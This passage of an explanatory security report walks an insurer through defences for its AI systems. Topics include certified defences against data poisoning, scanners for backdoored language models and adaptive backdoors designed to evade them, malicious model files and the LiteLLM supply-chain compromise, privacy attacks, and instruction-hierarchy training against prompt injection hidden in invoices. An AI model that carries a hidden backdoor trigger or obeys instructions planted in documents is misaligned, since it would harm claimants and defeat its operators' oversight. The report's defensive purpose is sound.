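Deep Partition Aggregation, a training method that Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limits the influence of every single example without having to identify the bad ones. With 250 groups, the insurer would use it as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training claim, divide it by 250 and use the remainder to assign the claim to a group. The group depends only on the claim's own contents, so adding a claim cannot move any other claim to a different group.
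2. Train a separate classifier on each group, with fixed settings, so that the same group always produces the same classifier.
3. Give each new claim to all 250 classifiers and choose the label with the most votes. A fixed rule settles ties.

Suppose a false claim gets 160 votes for "fraudulent", 60 for "honest" and 30 for "incomplete", and the ring wants the verdict to be "honest". Each poisoned claim that the ring adds to the training data enters one group, so it can change only one classifier's vote. At worst, that vote moves from "fraudulent" to "honest", which narrows the 100-vote gap by two. After 49 such changes the vote is 111 to 109, after 50 it is tied and the tie rule decides, and after 51 "honest" wins. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the verdict is safe against ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋ additions or deletions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and t is 1 if the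 runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering a claim already in the training data counts as one deletion and one addition, because it can affect two groups, so 25 altered claims might be enough to force a tie.

The ring would need at least about 50 false claims, and probably more, since one bad claim among hundreds will not always change a classifier's vote. Likewise, if the insurer's existing data produces this vote and contains no more than 49 false claims, removing them would not change the verdict. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not have fooled the classifiers without any poisoning. The guarantee is only that a limited amount of poison did not decide the verdict, which could still be wrong.

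The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from so few examples. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The last column below gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy without an attack | Additions or deletions tolerated for half the images |
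|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None, as fewer than half were correct |

A classifier can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, but it needs more for photographs, and fraud is presumably closer to photographs. If the insurer divides 200,000 claims into 250 groups, each classifier gets 800 claims, of which only 16 are fraudulent if the fraud rate is 2%. Even if every classifier agreed, the method would need at least 800 groups to rule out the effect of all 400 of the ring's claims. The method would work better combined with the limit of 20 claims per linked group.

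The results are much better if the insurer trusts the claims and worries only about their labels, as when an investigator may have been bribed. In a variant for this case, each classifier first learns general patterns from all the examples without their labels, then uses the labels from its own group. On CIFAR-10 with 250 groups, accuracy rose to 90.33%, and half the images would still be classified correctly if 124 labels were changed.

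*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method's guarantees somewhat by using each example to train several classifiers, in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If so, splitting and voting is already close to the best possible defence, and further progress would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

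The method is impractical for large language models. A model with 520 billion weights is estimated to need 11 trillion training tokens. Dividing them among 250 models would leave each with 44 billion, which at the same ratio suits a model with only about 2 billion weights. The developer would have to accept 250 much weaker models, or pay to train and run 250 large ones on too little text. Even if all 250 agreed on every token, the guarantee would cover at most 125 poisoned documents, half the number that sufficed for an attack in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

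### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

An organisation that downloads a language model usually has the weights but not the training data, so it may want to search the weights for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three observations. Poisoned models tend to reproduce parts of the poisoned documents when prompted in certain ways. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Partial or misspelt versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. It collects text that the model has memorised, tests recurring fragments for these signs, and produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

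According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time. Microsoft says the scanner works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure program code. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so the insurer could not run it on a model it only rents.

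Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 backdoored models and found that no method reliably exposed every backdoor. Three search methods that use the model's gradients found strings that made the model misbehave generally, but never recovered the planted trigger. Testing about 24,000 candidate strings one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the candidates included the real trigger. A defender wouldn't know to include it, especially if it was a phrase of several words.

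An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design the backdoor to avoid it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on 0 of 16 in an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. In eight of those 16 cases, the backdoor still worked every time. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a capable attacker has not planted a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that a malicious output can do less damage.

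### Model files that run code

Opening a downloaded model can also compromise the computer, even if the model's weights are unchanged. Many developers share models in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. These instructions can include calls to other functions, so a malicious file can run a program as soon as someone loads it.

Weights-only formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. The user still needs code that defines the model's structure and prepares its inputs, so some of the risk moves to that code. Formats considered safe can also have flaws. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability from early 2025 in the file format of Keras, a machine learning library. A malicious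 file could run code when loaded, even with Keras's safe mode on. The model-sharing site Hugging Face added detection rules for this flaw, but weeks later other scanners on the site still missed files that exploited it.

Such scanners mostly look for known signs of an attack inside the file. Digregorio and colleagues instead load the model and watch what it does to the computer. Loading a model normally involves a narrow range of actions, such as reading its own files, so starting another program or contacting a server is suspicious. They tested this method on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study. They observed no missed attacks and no false alarms, whereas an earlier tool that restricts what pickle files can do had a false-alarm rate above 20%.

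The large number of models is good evidence that the method rarely raises false alarms. The evidence that it catches attacks is weaker, because it rests on far fewer malicious examples, and a future attacker might delay the harmful action until the test is over. The method also looks only for attacks on the computer. A model with poisoned weights that approves false claims would pass, because approving a claim is normal behaviour for a model. The insurer should open a new model file on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or claims data, and should prefer weights-only files.

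### Signatures and the LiteLLM incident

A digital signature lets a user check who released a file. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and the file unchanged. Batzolis and colleagues note that no standard for signing models is widely adopted, so many models circulate without this check. Signing also depends on the publisher's security, as an incident in October 2026 showed.

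LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects software to more than a hundred language models. An insurer might well use it between its payment program and its assistant. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and gained control of the project's code repositories. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, confirms that LiteLLM's own release pipeline published the compromised version on 21 October. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, recounts that the attacker had pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository, and the pipeline built, signed and published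 the result. Checking the signature would not have helped, because it was genuine.

The malicious version stole passwords and access keys. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it used Python's startup mechanism, so it could run even when a program on the machine never used LiteLLM. It was available for about two hours on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within hours the attacker was trying out stolen credentials. The number of affected organisations is unknown, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. This was the project's second compromise of the year. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported that malicious LiteLLM releases might have exposed the credentials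 of more than 2,500 organisations.

Locked dependencies would have protected many users. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package that a program needs, and the installer rejects anything else. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that the compromise affected people who installed the package during those two hours without specifying an exact version. An insurer whose lock file named the previous version would have kept using it. The insurer could also wait a few days before adopting any new release, because other users often discover malicious ones quickly. Waiting also delays genuine security fixes, so urgent ones need a faster route with a manual check.

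A bill of materials lists a system's components, which helps after an incident. For an AI system, it should include the models, the datasets and any further training as well as the software packages. Neely asks whether a company could say which of its systems used a compromised component and which keys it would have to change. With an up-to-date list, the insurer could answer in minutes. But Batzolis and colleagues warn that someone can forge such a list, and that a very detailed one may help an attacker. The insurer should generate the list automatically from what is installed, and share the full version only with those who need it.

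### Testing the model that will actually run

A supplier's test results may not apply to the file the insurer deploys. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Batzolis and colleagues cite work in which a model looked harmless at full precision but behaved differently once quantised. Merging models can also pass on a backdoor. The insurer should therefore test the final, compressed version, record its hash, and configure its software to load only that file.

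Updates need the same treatment, because they often install automatically and come from a supplier the insurer already trusts. If the insurer rents a model, it has no file to hash, but it can ask for a fixed, dated version and advance notice of changes. It can also send the model a few hundred old messages with known correct answers every day. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the supplier has altered something. These tests would probably miss a backdoor, so the payment program should apply its limits no matter how well a new version scores.

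## Limiting theft of the model and leakage of its training data

The insurer's fraud classifier was trained on 200,000 past claims, many of which contain medical details. People who can query a model may be able to learn something about its training records, and someone who steals a copy can search it for as long as they like. Vassilev and colleagues list both copying a model and recovering its training data as privacy attacks.

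### Memorisation

A language model can lower its loss on most text by learning general patterns, such as which word usually follows "yours". No general pattern predicts a claimant's policy number, so the model can improve on it only by fitting its weights to that number, which researchers call memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that measured memorisation tends to be greater for rare or duplicated text, in larger models and with longer prompts. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that approximate copies can have the same effect as exact ones. If the insurer trained a language model on its old letters, deleting exact duplicates would still leave five slightly different letters about the same accident, and the model could memorise the details they share.

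A model may also complete a passage correctly by guessing. To separate guessing from memorisation, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open language model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training ended. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of 5,000 training passages and for only one of 5,000 later passages, which repeated text from the training data. When the model had to reproduce only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages but also on about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably guessing.

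Some texts are much easier to extract than this average suggests. An attacker who prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens at a time from *The Da Vinci Code*, making up to 100,000 attempts per passage, could expect to recover 12.3% of the novel word for word. The attacker needs the preceding text as a prompt, but may be able to supply it for an insurer's letter, which often starts with a name and address that other people know.

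The fraud classifier can't reproduce a claim, because it outputs only a probability. An assistant that looks up records can disclose them without having memorised anything, so the insurer has to prevent this by restricting the assistant's permissions.

### Membership inference and model inversion

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This matters most when being in the dataset is sensitive, as with a list of people investigated for fraud. In LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on the record looks more like the losses of the first group or the second.

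Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested LiRA on language models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, using 128 reference models per attack (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random unused one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained on each text once. Training a 44-million-weight model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

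Attacks that need less computation do worse. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. It ran them on the Pythia models, comparing text used before a fixed point in training with text used after it. None did significantly better than chance by AUC. Earlier tests had often compared old articles with new ones, which differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. On one of these tests, a program that looked only at which words appeared, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

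These results are reassuring for large language models that train on most texts only once, but they provide less evidence about the insurer's classifier, which may train on the same 200,000 claims many times.

Model inversion starts from a model's answer and works backwards to an input. To reconstruct a face, the attacker's program starts with an artificial one and keeps adjusting it until the model confidently gives the target person's name. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) used this method on models they had trained to name people in photographs. Human judges accepted up to 61.21% of the reconstructions as matching the private photographs. The attack needed full access to the model, including its weights.

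Many published success rates for model inversion are too high. The usual test asks a second classifier, trained on the same photographs, to identify the reconstructed face, but an image that fools one classifier often fools the other. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) instead used a general-purpose AI model to compare the faces. In one setup the success rate fell from 91% to 28%, and none of the 27 setups reached 80%.

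The fraud classifier has only two labels, so inverting it would produce something like a typical fraudulent claim rather than a particular person's record. A fraudster could still use the result to learn what to avoid.

### Differential privacy

The insurer can remove names and near-duplicates before training and avoid showing exact scores to outsiders. These measures reduce leakage but guarantee nothing. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much any single record can affect the trained model. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

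Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When delta (δ) is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it, so a smaller epsilon (ε) means more privacy. A nonzero δ allows for cases where that limit fails, and developers keep it tiny.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that the insurer used a certain claim in training. Seeing the model can multiply those 1-to-1 odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) derives this limit, and *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) generalizes it to other starting odds.

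| ε | Highest certainty from a 50% start | Highest certainty from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

An epsilon of 1 leaves the attacker with real doubt, while an epsilon of 8 rules out almost nothing. The table leaves out δ, and when δ is above zero, these limits can fail with some probability, as *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) explains.

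The standard way to train a model privately is DP-SGD, which changes the ordinary procedure as follows:

1. Choose a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record. The gradient is the list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the loss.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
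4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. Track the total privacy cost of all the steps so far, and stop before it exceeds the budget.

Clipping prevents one unusual claim from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise helps hide a movement of that size. A pattern that thousands of claims share still stands out, because their gradients add up.

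### What privacy costs

Google's VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch. This random sampling helps hide each sequence, so training needs less noise. The team tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, even counting near-copies, whereas they had detected some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

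The model is considerably less capable as a result. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, while its non-private counterpart, Gemma 3 1B, answered 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, it scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0%. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

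Later work found that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. Private training seems to spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model may invent a fact it might otherwise have remembered correctly. In a separate test with made-up facts, a small model trained with an epsilon of 13 or less failed to learn a fact that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

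A developer can instead start with an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only to further training on sensitive data, though this leaves the original training data unprotected. When Ramesh and colleagues did this with an older model, the share of supported claims on science topics fell only from 56.1% to 53.5% at an epsilon of 8. The loss can be much larger on other tasks. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the score of Llama 3.2 1B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.795 to 0.483 at an epsilon of 8. Lowering epsilon to 3 reduced the score by only another 0.02, so most of the loss came from using differential privacy at all.

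### Whether the guarantee protects the right thing

Critics object that a formal privacy budget may have these drawbacks and still protect the wrong unit. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, but a long document can fill several. Its developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and they count each repeated sequence separately. The insurer would face the same problem if it protected individual claims rather than customers. With an epsilon of 1 per claim, and ignoring δ, a customer with five claims has an effective epsilon of 5, which raises the attacker's highest certainty from 73% to 99.3%.

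The insurer can fix this by treating each customer as the unit of privacy and clipping the combined gradient of all that customer's claims. This requires more noise, or more data to keep the same accuracy. It also doesn't fully protect a passenger whose injuries appear in several other people's claims.

Defenders of larger budgets reply that the limits in the table describe the worst case, in which the attacker may know every other record in the training data. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows only a pool of records from which the developer drew half at random. It proves that some methods prevent this attacker from being more than two-thirds certain whether a record was used, even though those methods don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite epsilon. Realistic attacks may therefore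 fail even when epsilon is large, but a large epsilon doesn't guarantee that they will. Developers who rely on one need to test for leakage, for example by planting invented records in the training data and trying to extract them from the model.

Private training limits what a model learns from rare examples. This may be the hardest drawback for the insurer to accept, because new kinds of fraud are rare at first. The same limit reduces the effect of any single poisoned claim. The insurer could reasonably train the classifier with and without private training and compare how much fraud each version misses.

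### Copying the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without query limits, retrain it to remove its restrictions, and carry out attacks that need full access, such as the face reconstructions. The first defence is access control. The insurer can keep the classifier on one server, allow only the scoring program to read the weights, and require two people to approve any export.

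Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. Hardware isolation, often called confidential computing, protects the decrypted weights in memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A separate service releases the decryption key only after the hardware has proved which program it is running. A flaw in that program or in the hardware could still expose the weights.

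Large models are also slow to copy. A model with 520 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies about a terabyte. If the network allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, a thief would need more than three months to take it out. The fraud classifier might be only a few megabytes, so this limit would not protect it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. The budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

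| Level | Attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND judged level 5 unachievable at the time. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced stronger protection for its Claude Opus 4 model, with more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. The standard it was following was not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so it fell short of RAND's highest levels. The insurer might aim for level 2 or 3, since an employee with a memory stick is more likely to steal the model than a foreign state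 is.

### Training a copy on the model's answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a rival's model may break the terms of use, but it can be inexpensive. At 10 dollars per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost 10,000 dollars.

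In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from the models, using resellers and shared subscriptions to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

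China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and a smear, Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. According to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

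The agencies also describe distillation as generally legitimate and useful, so the dispute is about access and permission. Their case is strongest where companies used intermediaries to hide who was querying the models. It is weaker for GPT-oss-20b, which is also on their list, because OpenAI released its weights publicly.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (2026), in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. If the official is right, restricting sales of advanced chips to China will achieve less than Washington hopes, because Chinese developers can draw on American models instead.

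Rate limits slow distillation, but an attacker can spread the work over many accounts: a thousand accounts limited to a million tokens a day each can still collect a billion a day. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to compare suspicious activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The insurer can make its own classifier harder to imitate by showing claimants only the decision, since an attacker would learn much more per claim from an exact fraud score.

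The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Wrongly suspecting an honest customer could harm that customer, who might not know why the answers had become worse. An insurer that sends thousands of similar messages through one account could come under suspicion, which is another reason for its daily tests on old messages.

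## Training models to withstand hostile inputs

A fraudster who can't tamper with the insurer's training data or steal its classifier still decides what goes into a claim. Suppose the insurer adds a model that estimates from photographs whether damage to a car is genuine. A fraudster could try to alter a photograph enough to change the model's answer but too slightly for staff to notice.

### Why a small change can flip the answer

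A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. Changing one of them by 0.03 hardly affects the model's answer. But an attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each number makes a wrong answer more likely, and then change all 3,072 slightly at once.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a photograph is fake, and its log-odds (the natural logarithm of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or about 2.2) change by 0.05 for each unit of change in any one of the photograph's 3,072 numbers. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255, about 3% of the scale, can lower the log-odds by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.05, or about 4.8, which leaves the model only 7% sure. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically shift the log-odds by about 0.09, which leaves the model 89% to 91% sure. A model that handles grainy photographs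 well may therefore fail badly under attack. Real networks don't respond in exact proportion to each change, but over such short distances the approximation is often good enough for an attacker.

### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, the developer searches for the most damaging alteration of each training example and trains the model on the result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

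min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. S is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may make, for example all those that change no value in x by more than 8/255. The inner part looks for the alteration that raises the loss most, E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer part looks for weights that keep the average low.

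Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and shift each one to a random point within the permitted limit.
2. Hold the weights fixed and calculate how the loss would change if each number in the photograph rose slightly.
3. Move every number by a small amount, say 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
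4. Bring back any number that has strayed more than 8/255 from its original value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps ten times.
6. Calculate the loss on the altered photographs with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

If a number starts at 0.500 and its random shift takes it to 0.510, three moves of 0.008 would take it to 0.534, and the projection would return it to 0.531. Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten repetitions takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

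Earlier developers had often used a single large step instead of several small ones, which takes less computation but produces a weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues ran the multi-step attack from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, although they couldn't rule out rare, more damaging alterations that their search had missed. They also found that a robust model needs a considerably larger network than one that only classifies unaltered images.

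On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, their model classified 46% correctly under their strongest attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests such models with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, some of which use the model's weights. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard records the lower score as well. These were some of its CIFAR-10 results in April 2026, for changes of up to 8/255:

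| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A combination of an ordinary and a robust model (2024) | 95.23% | 68.06% |

The most robust model was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, but an attacker could still make it misclassify about a quarter of the test images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the top model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 42.66% under attack and 75.22% without one.

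There is reason to distrust any new defence that has faced only standard attacks, because a more suitable attack can lower its score. One model on the RobustBench list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a more suitable attack reduced its score to 73.10%. The score of a much weaker defence from 2020 fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Because S contains only changes of up to 8/255, training against it gives the insurer no assurance about a photograph that the fraudster has rotated or cropped, or about a genuine photograph of somebody else's damaged car.

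### Randomised smoothing

A model's measured accuracy under attack can always fall when someone invents a better attack. Randomised smoothing instead proves that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. The program makes many copies of the photograph and adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. It runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

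*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this answer stays the same for every alteration shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. p_A is the probability that the classifier gives the top answer to a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the radius simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

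This result comes from treating every possible photograph as a point in space and the noisy copies as a cloud around the original. The classifier gives the top answer in some region that contains a share p_A of the cloud. The attacker tries to move the cloud until less than half of it is inside that region. The worst region for the defender has a flat edge at right angles to the direction of movement. For such a region to contain a share p_A of the cloud, its edge must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the cloud's original centre. Until the centre crosses the edge, more than half of the cloud remains inside and the majority answer cannot change.

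If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "genuine", Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. Changing one number in the photograph from 0 to 1 gives an alteration of length 1, which the certificate covers. Changing two numbers this way gives a length of 1.41, which exceeds the radius. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover every attack that the leaderboard permits either.

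The program has to estimate p_A because it can't try every possible noise pattern. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which takes a few samples to identify the top answer and then many more to find a value that p_A very probably exceeds. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the insurer accepts a chance of 1 in 1,000, and every sample gives the same answer. With 1,000 samples, the program can certify a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 samples increases the radius only to 1.91 and takes a hundred times as much computation per photograph.

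Smoothing can also certify a wrong answer, such as a fake photograph classified as genuine. The added noise makes images harder to classify. With σ at 0.5, the noise in a 3,072-number photograph has a typical length of about 28, far more than the certified radius of 1.16. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p_A but hides more of the picture, which tends to lower p_A. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed models.

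The method suits photographs better than the rest of a claim. The insurer could add a little normally distributed noise to the amount claimed, but there is no obvious way to add it to the name of a garage.

### Ranking instructions by source

The assistant poses a different problem, because a hidden instruction in an invoice can be several sentences long. Developers cannot define a set of small changes that covers every harmful invoice. Instead, they train language models to prioritize instructions by source, an approach that Eric Wallace and others proposed in 2024.

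*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ranks instructions. The system message from the model's provider comes first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and anything a tool returns. The insurer's instructions would normally count as the developer's message, a claimant's message as the user's, and the text of an invoice as a tool result. The model should start with the highest-ranking instruction and work down, following each one only if it is compatible with those above it. If the insurer tells the assistant to discuss only the claimant's own policy, the assistant should reply in French if the claimant asks, but refuse to describe a neighbour's claim.

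Taken literally, this rule could let the model follow a request in an invoice for an additional payment, if no higher-ranking instruction forbids it. The insurer should therefore state in its own message that nothing in an attachment counts as an instruction, and make sure its software passes the invoice to the model as a tool result. If the software pastes the invoice into the insurer's own message, the training will lead the model to give the fraudster's request the same priority as the insurer's instructions.

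Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on simple tasks that a short program could mark. In one task, a high-ranking message told the model never to reveal a PIN. A second language model, without safety restrictions, then wrote a lower-ranking message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. The attacking model tested a draft, revised it based on the result, and submitted a final version when it judged a draft good enough or ran out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini received a reward when the program found that it had kept to the rule. The attacks got harder as training went on, because the attacking model was practising against a model that was itself improving.

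Across 16 tests, the average share of conflicts the model resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the tests differed considerably from the training tasks, so the model had learned more than how to protect PINs. However, its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

Other researchers have varied the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) has the model reason about how the system and user messages relate before it answers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and uses a small program to produce the response to each, so the model can learn which response to prefer.

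### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

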